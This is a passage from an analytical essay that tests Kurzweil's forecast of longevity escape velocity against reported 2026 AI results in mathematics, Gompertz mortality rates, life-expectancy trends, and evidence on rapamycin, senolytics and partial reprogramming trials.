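His last obstacle is physical law. He first writes that certain laws "appear to be unbreakable", but later calls physical laws "absolute". The first wording fits the evidence better, because experiments test a law only under the conditions that somebody has tried. The real laws of nature are absolute, but physicists can't be certain that they have found them. His examples also differ in strength. He says flatly that nobody can travel faster than light, and adds that "pudding does not unstir". Pudding left alone doesn't, but someone with enough energy and time could in principle separate the ingredients again.

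Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other four obstacles over time, for instance by designing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. The history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR supports his view. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but he says they took another 25 years to realise that the system could be used for general gene editing. Much of that delay came from the lack of an idea, so more intelligence could have shortened it. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

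### Limits that fell in 2026

Mathematics has few of these obstacles. Nobody has to wait for cells to grow, for example, so it shows what intelligence can do when little else limits progress. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several old questions about how much work a calculation needs.

| Calculation | Earlier view | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | About n log n steps is the minimum | Slightly fewer steps are enough |
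| Solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables | Time must grow exponentially with n | It can grow more slowly than that |
| Fourier transform of N samples | Unclear whether anything beats N log N | About N√(log N) operations, and no fewer, in linear circuits |
| Multiplying two n × n matrices | The work probably grows almost as slowly as n² | It grows as n^(9/4) in arithmetic circuits |
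| Computing a matrix's permanent | No efficient arithmetic method exists | Confirmed |

A supposed limit on how fast numbers can be multiplied has turned out to be wrong before. The method children learn takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old found a better method in 1960. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the minimum was about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieves this. They did not prove that no faster method was possible, although Spektrum's *Mathematik* reported that they had, so the minimum was still a conjecture.

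OpenAI's model then found a way to multiply integers in fewer than n log n steps. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" but plausible, and notes that most of the other results released with it were at least supposed to be true. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the step count as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". By that formula, the number of steps needed to multiply two numbers with 10^30 digits each falls by less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the result.

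The 3-SAT result overturned an assumption that other researchers had built on. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponential-time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that solving a puzzle with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero, and many other hardness results depended on it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Anthropic's internal Claude model also found one, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

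Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, compared this to waking up and learning from an AI that the speed of light is not the speed limit of the universe. But the two limits rest on different evidence. People believed the exponential-time hypothesis largely because clever researchers had looked for a much faster method and failed, and that failure is weaker evidence once a better searcher arrives. The light limit rests on measurements of how particles and signals behave, which greater intelligence doesn't change. Measurements can also mislead, as they did with Newton's mechanics, which fails at high speeds. But any replacement for relativity must still agree with every measurement already made, so a loophole would have to lie in conditions nobody has tested.

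The October release also bears on the premise that intelligence finds whatever is there to be found. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. The model left most of the problems unsolved. The share solved will probably rise, since OpenAI could have tried harder and AI has solved more problems since then, but nobody knows how close AI can get to solving them all.

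### Limits that AI proved

Some of the same systems established limits that no later intelligence can pass. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and decades of work brought it to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest conceivable value, since the answer has n² entries. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that it can go no lower.

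The proof starts from the assumption that a faster method exists. Such a method could be used repeatedly to shrink certain networks, built to check whether a list contains duplicates, until they were smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately. That is a contradiction, so no faster method exists.

This lower bound on matrix multiplication will stand for the calculations it covers. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that it applies to circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or other quantities, and that nobody has proved it for circuits that work on individual bits. The post compares the result to the ancient problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, which mathematicians eventually proved impossible, although a ruler with two marks on it makes it possible. Getting past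 a proved limit requires changing the rules, and nobody knows whether working with bits would help with matrices.

One release disproved a supposed limit on how few operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and established the real limit. The standard method, in use since 1965, takes about N log N operations for a signal of N values. Maier, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), explains that the log N factor can be reduced to its square root, but no further, when each step combines two values into a weighted sum.

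Anthropic and OpenAI also proved that no arithmetic circuit of manageable size computes the permanent, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes how such results changed his confidence in P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. His confidence fell from 97 to 95 percent when the exponential-time hypothesis failed and rose to 96 after the proof about the permanent, so more intelligence can make a limit look either weaker or stronger.

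### New proofs and new laws

AI has also produced results in physics, but most of the prominent ones are calculations or proofs within existing theories. OpenAI has reported a proof that certain quantum field theories in four dimensions, including the theory of the strong nuclear force, are mathematically sound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Such a proof would show that an existing theory is well defined, but it wouldn't predict a new effect. Similarly, according to a post carried by Planet Musings, a very difficult particle-physics calculation by Anthropic's models surprised experts but was in a sense a maths problem.

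A theory of quantum gravity would be a bigger step, because it could change what physicists think is possible. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions that AI helped produce a "candidate framework" for such a theory in November. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, without getting a realistic theory. It argues more broadly that experiments have to decide between rival theories, however many AI can write.

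AI has found new regularities in particular materials. In 2025, for example, physicists at Emory University trained a neural network on the motions of dust particles in a plasma, and the results revealed errors in common assumptions about the forces between them. But no AI appears to have found a new fundamental law that experiments confirm, and skill at proofs may not help. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the recent proofs doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding.

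Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this kind of originality by training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea umană*, 2026). In February he said that existing systems don't generate hypotheses of that calibre. By October he expected human-level AI within two to three years and thought it might transform physics first (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

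The 1911 cutoff is a good choice because it tests whether an AI can find a law when much of the evidence is already available. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. A failure would be hard to interpret, because developers now train AI on far more text than survives from before 1911. A success would make it more credible that machines will find whatever is physically possible, but it would not be evidence that faster-than-light travel is possible.

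程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes another version of the test, in which an AI trained only on data up to 1901 has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Newton's mechanics sets no maximum speed, so an AI that passed would have discovered the light limit rather than a way around it.

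## What outrunning ageing would require in numbers

Kurzweil's forecast of escape velocity by 2032 is mainly a claim about how fast medicine will improve. Demographers have measured how fast the risk of death rises with age and how fast the risk at a given age has fallen over time. Comparing the two rates shows how much faster medicine would have to improve to reach escape velocity.

### How risk rises with age

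The hazard rate is the chance of dying per year for someone still alive at a given age. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that among adults it grows by roughly the same percentage with every year of age. The Gompertz law is

h(x) = a·e^(bx),

where h(x) is the hazard rate at age x, a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how steeply it climbs. According to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, human death rates double about every eight years of adult age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a = 0.000058 and b = 0.085 for US men in the 2010s, so a man's yearly risk is a little under 1 percent at 60 and about 5 percent at 80.

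The law fits death rates very well through most of old age. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, applied it to people aged 50 to 100 in 19 industrialised countries, one birth year at a time. For a typical birth year, it accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in death rates. At extreme ages the risk of dying seems to level off at about 50 percent a year, although errors in the records of very old people may exaggerate the levelling. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, points out that other species follow other patterns. A steady doubling of risk is therefore not inevitable for every living thing.

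### The pace needed to stand still

Suppose that death rates at every age fall by a fraction r each year. Someone now aged x will be x + t after t years, and will then face a yearly risk of

a·e^(b(x + t)) × (1 − r)^t.

Each year, ageing multiplies the risk by e^b and progress multiplies it by 1 − r. The two cancel when 1 − r = e^(−b). If risk doubles every eight years of age, e^b is 2^(1/8), so

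r = 1 − 2^(−1/8) ≈ 0.083.

Death rates at every age would therefore have to fall by about 8.3 percent a year. Each person's risk of dying in the coming year would then stay constant as they aged, and so would their remaining life expectancy. This is the threshold of longevity escape velocity. The fall would also have to continue indefinitely. After 80 years the risk at each age would be about a thousandth of today's, and if progress stopped, everyone's risk would start doubling every eight years again.

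Actual progress has been much slower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracked mortality in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the average yearly fall in the probability of dying within each age band.

| Ages | Men, 1990s | Men, 2000s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2000s | Women, 2010s |
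|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 75–84 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

At ages 75 to 84, death rates fell by an average of about 1.5 percent a year, and they would have to fall between five and six times as fast to outrun ageing. At 1.5 percent, a person's own risk of dying still doubles about every 9.7 years instead of every eight. The weakest figure in the table, for women aged 55 to 74 in the 2010s, partly reflects behaviour. Bonnet and colleagues think that smoking, which spread later among women in western Germany than in other countries, probably explains the rise in deaths there. Some of the lost progress could therefore be recovered without any new science.

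Dividing the yearly improvement by b gives the number of years of age by which the whole risk curve moves each year. In Germany, according to *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the curve has been moving about 14 years per century for women and 21 for men, while escape velocity requires 100.

### What stopping ageing would leave

Ending ageing would not end death, because any constant risk above zero eventually kills everyone, and a risk that stopped rising with age could still be high. With a constant hazard h, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−ht), the mean remaining life is 1/h, and the median is (ln 2)/h. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the mean is 1,000 years and the median about 693. Roughly 37 percent of people would live at least another 1,000 years, and 5 percent at least another 3,000.

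If everyone kept the risk of dying that a 30-year-old in Switzerland faces today, the median lifespan would be 1,759 years. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated this from real death rates in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*.

These very long lives belong to people whose risk of dying stops rising while they are young. An American man of 84, Kurzweil's age in 2032, has a yearly risk of about 7 percent by the formula above. If it stayed at 7 percent, he would live about 14 more years on average. That would be a remarkable medical achievement, but doctors would have to lower his risk to give him centuries.

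### De Grey's argument

The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey proposed outrunning ageing. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he compared an ageing person to someone who has walked off a cliff. Weak jet propulsion only delays the landing, but with enough thrust the person rises. He put the threshold at a fall in death rates of about 10 percent a year, because death rates rise by roughly that much with each year of age in the years when most people die.

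De Grey's argument starts from repair. A drug that slows the build-up of damage does little for a 70-year-old who already has most of it, but a therapy that removes damage could make that person's body work like a younger one. He listed seven categories of molecular and cellular damage and thought that therapies for all of them were technically foreseeable. The first versions would be incomplete, but if they added 30 percent to healthy life, their first users would gain about 20 years, during which researchers could develop better versions. The second generation would give researchers time to develop the third, and so on.

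If the risk of death doubles every eight years, as in the Gompertz model, 20 years of ageing multiply it by 2^(20/8), or about 5.7. A new round of repairs every 20 years would have to cut the risk by that factor each time. That is a large cut, but the repairs never have to be perfect or arrive all at once. This schedule would also sharply divide people of nearly the same age. Those slightly too old when the first therapies arrive would spend their extra years frail and die before the next round. De Grey estimated that if the 10 percent fall continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

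The argument is weakest on the damage that each round of therapy leaves behind. Early therapies will presumably repair whatever is easiest, while the remaining damage keeps accumulating. Efimov and colleagues modelled an extreme case in which medicine has removed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the changes in DNA that build up in the body's cells during life. The median lifespan was 146 to 194 years, far short of 1,759. Nerve cells and heart muscle cells set the limit because the body hardly replaces them, while the liver could last for thousands of years. "Upper bound" in the paper's title is too strong, because the model depends on rough estimates of how many mutations kill a cell and how many cells an organ can lose, and it leaves out large-scale cell replacement. Still, the model shows how one unrepaired kind of damage could cancel most of the benefit of repairing the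 others.

The time needed for testing could also interrupt the sequence of treatments. Channel 24 notes that confirming a treatment's long-term effect may take decades, since showing that it adds 20 years of life requires evidence that people lived those years.

The delay would matter less for a very powerful therapy. Suppose it cut the death rate of 80-year-old men by a factor of 5.7. In a one-year trial with 1,000 men in each group, about 52 untreated men and nine treated men would die. Doctors would know within a year that the therapy worked, though not how long the benefit would last.

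De Grey was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil is. He wrote that effective therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100.

### Does science already give back five months a year?

Kurzweil estimates that people get back four months of life expectancy for each year that passes. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) gives his estimate as about five months, which makes the task look nearly half done. In remarks collected in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says more cautiously that people who are diligent about their health get back "as much as four months". Whether he is right depends on which life expectancy he means.

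Life expectancy at birth, the familiar measure, depends heavily on deaths in childhood, so it can rise without older people living longer. Preventing one infant death per hundred births adds about 0.8 years to the average, while preventing one death per hundred at age 85 adds only about 0.06, because people of that age have few years left. US life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, but *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* stresses that gains from age 65 onward were quite slow.

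Even life expectancy at birth has recently risen by well under four months a year. Bonnet and colleagues found that Western European men gained about 100 days per year from 1992 to the mid-2000s and women about 72, but by 2018–2019 the gains had dropped to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The tenth of regions with the lowest male life expectancy did gain more than four months a year in the 1990s, largely by catching up with the rest. The regions with the highest life expectancy are probably a better guide to what diligent people can expect, and in the 2010s life expectancy there rose by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women.

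Escape velocity concerns remaining life expectancy, which falls by less than a year for each year a person survives, even without scientific progress. Channel 24 gives figures from the US Social Security Administration, whose table shows a man of 60 with 21.79 years left and a man of 61 with 21.04. A man who lives from 60 to 61 therefore loses only nine months. The table assumes that death rates never change, so the other three months don't come from scientific progress. He gains them because he has survived a year in which some men of his age died. A woman of 60 gains two months in the same way.

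Medical progress adds to the three months gained from survival. If death rates above 60 fall by 1.5 percent a year, the risk curve moves by 0.015/0.085, or about 0.18 years, per calendar year. For the man of 60 this is worth 0.18 × 9 months, or about 1.6 months, which brings the total to about 4.6. Kurzweil's figure is therefore roughly right as a total for a man of 60, but only about a third of it comes from medical progress. His forecast thus requires the medical contribution to rise more than fivefold, from about 1.6 months to the nine that the man loses. A factor of 2.4 would be enough only if five months out of twelve were already due to medical progress.

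### The slowdown

Several recent studies have found that gains in life expectancy are slowing, whereas Kurzweil expects them to speed up. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) studied cohort life expectancy, the average length of life of people born in the same year, in 23 rich countries with low mortality. They used six forecasting methods to fill in the missing death rates for everyone born up to 2000, because most people born after 1938 are still alive or died too recently for a complete record.

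For women born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that rate, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six forecasting methods predict gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicts an average of 100 years for any group born by 2000.

Forecasting methods of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose outcomes they could check. The least accurate method's forecasts were too low by 2.4 years on average, or 79 percent of the gap between its later forecasts and the straight-line trend. The most accurate method was off by 0.4 years, or 13 percent of its gap, and it still forecasts a slowdown, to 0.29. The true slowdown may well be milder than most of the methods forecast, but it is unlikely to be just a forecasting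 error.

Much of the slowdown has also happened already. In Switzerland, which often had the highest life expectancy, more than half of it comes from children under five, because so few of them now die that there is little left to gain. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast pace of improvement at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52. But Kurzweil's forecast requires death rates to fall more than five times as fast as they have been, so doubling the pace is a modest test of it. The study shows how far current trends are from escape velocity, but it doesn't rule out a sudden break in them.

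*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky and three colleagues, 2024) analysed death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with some of the longest-lived populations: Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Outside the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, or about 0.22 years per year, and in most places the rise was slowing. The paper defines "radical" life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years per year. These populations were no longer gaining that much, though it is far less than escape velocity requires.

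Lifespan.io's *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports their finding that an average of 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born recently in these places would live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, the shares were only 12.8 and 4.4 percent. It also reports that raising male life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 percent cut in deaths from all causes, and raising female life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 percent cut. The male figure is close to what the Gompertz law implies for a one-year gain, but the female figure is about twice what the law implies, so it deserves some caution. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

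### What past trends leave out

The main reply to Olshansky is that nobody was treating ageing between 1990 and 2019. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, says in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that health services had no strategies for slowing ageing then, so data from the period can't show whether such strategies would work. Blagosklonny adds in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (2021) that treatments which slow ageing in animals also raise their maximum lifespan. De Grey, quoted by Lifespan.io, accepts the data but objects that Olshansky's title calls a breakthrough implausible without giving any reason.

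De Grey has a point about the title, but the paper's text is more carefully worded. Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that the limits they found are "not brick walls", and that medicine aimed at the causes of ageing could move them. The two sides mostly agree that radical life extension needs a breakthrough of that kind, and disagree about how likely one is. In 2000 Olshansky made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks that someone already alive then will reach 150. Austad told Lifespan.io that the 2024 paper doesn't affect the bet, since both men had assumed that only a breakthrough could get anyone to 150.

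The same reply weakens Kurzweil's extrapolation. If the record contains no treatment for ageing, the months he says science now gives back come from ordinary medicine and public health, and there is no reason to expect them to grow to twelve on their own. He argues in Fortune that simulated trials will make the old linear models of medical progress obsolete. That may be true, but it is a forecast about new methods and doesn't follow from the trend in death rates.

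### Ceilings on the human lifespan

Forecasters who predicted a limit to life expectancy have a poor record. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the highest attainable life expectancy at 64.75 years, which women in New Zealand had already passed. Bonnet and colleagues recall that many people in the 1960s thought progress was nearly over because medicine had brought most infectious diseases under control. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then produced large new gains. This record is a good reason to doubt that the present slowdown is permanent. But even while life expectancy was passing the predicted limits, the highest female life expectancy in the world rose by only about three months a year.

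Whether individuals have a maximum age is a separate dispute. McCarthy and Wang recount that a biblical psalm puts the limit at 80 and that the Romans put it at 100 or 110. The record is 122 years, and nobody has broken it since 1997. Some demographers take this as a sign of a fixed limit, but so few people reach 110 that a record could stand for decades by luck alone. If people past 110 have an even chance of dying each year, only about one in 4,000 of those who reach that age will live to 122.

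Better evidence for a limit comes from how the risk of death rises with age. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *COMPENSATION EFFECT OF MORTALITY*, compared life tables for 241 countries and regions. In populations with lower death rates in early adulthood, the risk rose more steeply with age, and the curves converged at about age 94.5, almost the same age as in data from before the 1960s. This stability suggests that most past progress prevented early deaths without slowing ageing. The age of convergence isn't a maximum lifespan, since people do live past it.

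McCarthy and Wang found the same pattern through most of history, but not for people born between about 1900 and 1950. In this group, death rates in old age have been falling without the curve getting steeper, so deaths are coming later and not just bunching up below a fixed age. The oldest members of the group are only now approaching the record. Anyone born in 1910 who is still alive would turn 122 in 2032, so the record could fall during the 2030s even without a treatment for ageing.

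## Treatments for ageing and what AI adds to them

Evolution explains ageing better than physics does. In the wild, most animals die of hunger, infection or predators long before they grow old. A gene that does harm only in old age therefore hardly affects how many offspring its carriers leave, and natural selection barely removes it, as the British biologist Peter Medawar argued in the early 1950s. Thomas Kirkwood added in 1977 that an animal can't use the same energy for repair and breeding. The animals that leave the most offspring repair themselves just well enough to stay healthy for as long as they usually survive in the wild, and the damage they don't repair builds up.

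If this is right, animals in safer places should evolve to age more slowly. Austad reported in 1993 that opossums on an island off Georgia, which had lived without large predators for thousands of years, survived longer than mainland opossums, and that their tendons stiffened more slowly. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live past 30, and their death rate hardly seems to rise with age. The cells that produce eggs and sperm have renewed themselves for billions of years, so a child of 40-year-old parents still starts life young. Ageing can evidently be undone in single cells, but undoing it throughout an adult body while the organs keep working is much harder.

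### Rapamycin and drug combinations

Rapamycin blocks mTOR, a protein that cells use to sense nutrients, so cells grow less and recycle more of their worn-out parts. Doctors already prescribe the drug to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs. In *Bench to bedside*, Lamming (2026) calls it the most reproducible drug against ageing, because a US government testing programme and at least twelve other groups have studied its effect on mouse lifespan and mostly found that it lengthens life. Even mice that started taking it at 20 months, roughly 60 in human terms, typically lived about 10 percent longer.

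Combining drugs can extend mouse lifespan more than using one alone. In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) gave mice rapamycin every other week together with trametinib, a cancer drug that blocks a different growth signal. Median lifespan rose by 34.9 percent in females and 27.4 percent in males, compared with about 17 percent for rapamycin alone. The advantage is clearer in females, because continuous rapamycin alone had raised lifespan by 28.6 percent in males in an earlier study of the same cross of mice. The mice started the combination at six months, as young adults, so the result doesn't show how much it would help someone who is already old.

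Large percentage gains can also mislead when the untreated animals are short-lived. Lamming lists a study in which rapamycin lengthened the lives of male mice by 43 percent, but the untreated males lived only 509 days. The treated males lived about 728 days, less than untreated males did in most of the other studies.

Some of the benefit comes from delaying cancer, a common cause of death in laboratory mice. In the experiment by Gkioni and colleagues, about half of the untreated females and 70 percent of the untreated males had liver tumours at 24 months, and the combination reduced the number of tumours. Delaying cancer would benefit people less. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age, the Gompertz law implies that eliminating it would add only a little over three years of life. The combination also reduced inflammation in the brain, kidneys and muscles, so its effect on cancer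 probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

The human results are modest so far. Lamming describes a trial in which six weeks of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved the response of people over 65 to a flu vaccine. The 48-week PEARL trial found no effect on its main measure, the fat around internal organs, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. PEARL was a weak test because the capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose. In a 13-week exercise trial of 40 sedentary adults, those taking rapamycin could stand up from a chair fewer times than those taking a placebo. The drug can also weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar.

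None of these trials was designed to measure survival. The closest evidence comes from 66 marmosets, which are small monkeys. Preliminary results suggest that those given rapamycin lived 15 percent longer.

### Removing senescent cells

Some damaged cells stop dividing but don't die. These senescent cells accumulate with age and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Darren Baker and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic engineered mice so that a drug would kill cells with an active p16 gene, a common sign of senescence. In 2016 they reported that killing these cells lengthened the mice's median lifespan by about a quarter. *A Mechanism‐Based Framework for Anti‐Aging Strategies* credits the group's first results, from 2011, with starting the search for senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells without genetic engineering.

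The most studied senolytic treatment combines dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, with quercetin, a plant compound. *Senotherapeutics in Malignant Brain Cancer Therapy* reports that the pair reduced disability and improved survival in mice. In the mouse study, which Ming Xu and colleagues published in 2018, mice that started treatment at 24 to 27 months lived 36 percent longer from then on than untreated mice. Their total lifespan increased by a much smaller percentage.

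*Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* counts fewer than ten published human studies of senolytics, only a minority of them randomised. One trial tested dasatinib plus quercetin for 20 weeks in 60 healthy women past menopause. The drugs had no clear effect on the main measure, a marker of bone loss. Bone density improved among the women with the most senescent cells, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, which can easily produce a pattern by chance. Physical function improved in a pilot study of 14 patients with lung fibrosis, but the study had no comparison group.

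It is also unclear how many senescent cells the drugs remove in people. *DNA Methylation Signatures of Cellular Senescence Are Not Reversed by Senolytic Treatment* used data from mice and from people who had taken senolytics, including 19 who took dasatinib and quercetin for three days a month over six months. The chemical patterns typical of senescent cells remained after treatment. Either the drugs miss many of these cells or the patterns are a poor way to count them.

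### Partial reprogramming

A skin cell and a nerve cell carry almost the same DNA but behave differently because chemical marks, known collectively as the epigenome, keep some genes on and others off. These marks change with age. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. Partial reprogramming switches on some or all of these genes for a short time. The aim is to restore a younger pattern of marks without changing the cell's type.

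The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, a co-founder of Life Biosciences, believes that ageing results largely from lost epigenetic information rather than irreversible damage. Life Biosciences (2026) presented its first human trial as a test of whether restoring that information can treat disease. If Sinclair is right, one kind of treatment might help many tissues. But restoring epigenetic information doesn't replace dead cells or correct DNA mutations, and in the model by Efimov and colleagues those mutations would still limit lifespan.

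The best-known result on lifespan comes from *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes* (Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used viruses to deliver three of Yamanaka's genes to male mice aged 124 weeks, which they compare to people of about 77. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks and the untreated ones 8.86, hence the widely quoted 109 percent gain in remaining lifespan. Total lifespan rose by about 7 percent, from 133 weeks to 142.5. By the paper's conversion from mouse to human ages, that is about six years, which would be impressive for a treatment that starts at 77.

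### The first human trial

Life Biosciences is testing ER-100, a treatment that uses the same three genes, on people with glaucoma. Glaucoma damages the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve, and adults don't normally regrow them. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), the first patient, a man in his early seventies, received the injection in California in April.

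A harmless virus carries the genes into the cells after a single injection into the eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes doxycycline, an antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off if something goes wrong (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). The trial is in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Researchers plan to enrol 18 participants aged 40 to 85, some of them with a condition in which poor blood flow suddenly damages the optic nerve (registry entry, copied in *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*).

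In October, Life Biosciences reported results from 56 days after treatment for the first three participants, all with glaucoma. None had a serious side effect, and an independent safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group. Two of the three did better on a visual field test, in which people report seeing faint lights at many points in their field of vision. Their scores rose by over 4 decibels at 28 percent or more of the points, which means they could detect lights there that were less than half as bright as before.

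In *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, Park (2026) calls these early signs of improved vision, which is about as much as the data support. Visual field scores vary from day to day, especially in damaged parts of the field, and people often improve with practice. Participants also knew they had received the treatment. James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist who did not take part, told Business Insider that the treatment might have improved signals from surviving tissue without fully regenerating anything.

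### One tissue and a whole person

Even if ER-100 restored the optic nerve completely, the patient's heart, arteries and brain would be as old as before. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, the company's chief scientific officer, told Ledford that the company isn't attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet but hopes to someday. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* finds no clinical evidence that this method rejuvenates the whole body.

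Delivering the genes to the whole body would take far more virus. Cano Macip and colleagues gave their mice about 6 × 10^13 virus particles per kilogram. The same dose per kilogram in a 70-kilogram person would be about 20,000 times the first dose of ER-100. Other gene therapies have caused fatal liver failure at doses only a few times higher per kilogram. In the mice, the genes reached the liver and heart well but hardly worked in the brain, despite the large dose.

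Organs also differ in how much reprogramming they tolerate. *Cell Reprogramming* reports that months of treatment lowered the epigenetic age of skin and kidneys in normal mice but had no apparent effect on several other tissues. In the heart, a short treatment helps repair, but a long one makes muscle cells lose their specialised form. In *Oxidative stress drives liver failure during in vivo partial reprogramming*, Eom, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that prolonged use of all four genes killed mice through liver damage, without any tumours. ER-100 leaves out the fourth gene, which can cause cancer, but a whole-body version would still need a safe dose for every organ.

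A pill might avoid the problem of delivery. Primera Hora's *Inician primeros ensayos clínicos para revertir la edad en humanos* (2026) says that Sinclair's team has used AI to search trillions of molecules for ones that could replace the gene therapy, and that an age-reversal pill could be available by 2035. The animal evidence is less encouraging so far. *In Vivo Chemical Reprogramming Is Associated With a Toxic Accumulation* (Mitchell, de Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) found that a chemical mixture that made cells look younger in the laboratory caused toxic fat droplets to build up in living animals.

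### Which steps AI has shortened

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals, and take it through three phases of human trials before a regulator reviews the results. The times and success rates for the last four steps below come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

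| Step | Usual time | Drugs that pass | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Varies | About a year in fast programmes |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 to 2 years | Varies | Little so far |
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% | Perhaps fewer failures |
| Phase 2, first test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | Unclear |
| Phase 3, large trials | 3.3 years | 58% | Little so far |
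| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Little so far |

The last four steps take 10.5 years on average, and about 8 percent of drugs pass all of them. At that pace, a drug that enters human trials today would reach patients in 2037, five years after Kurzweil's date for escape velocity.

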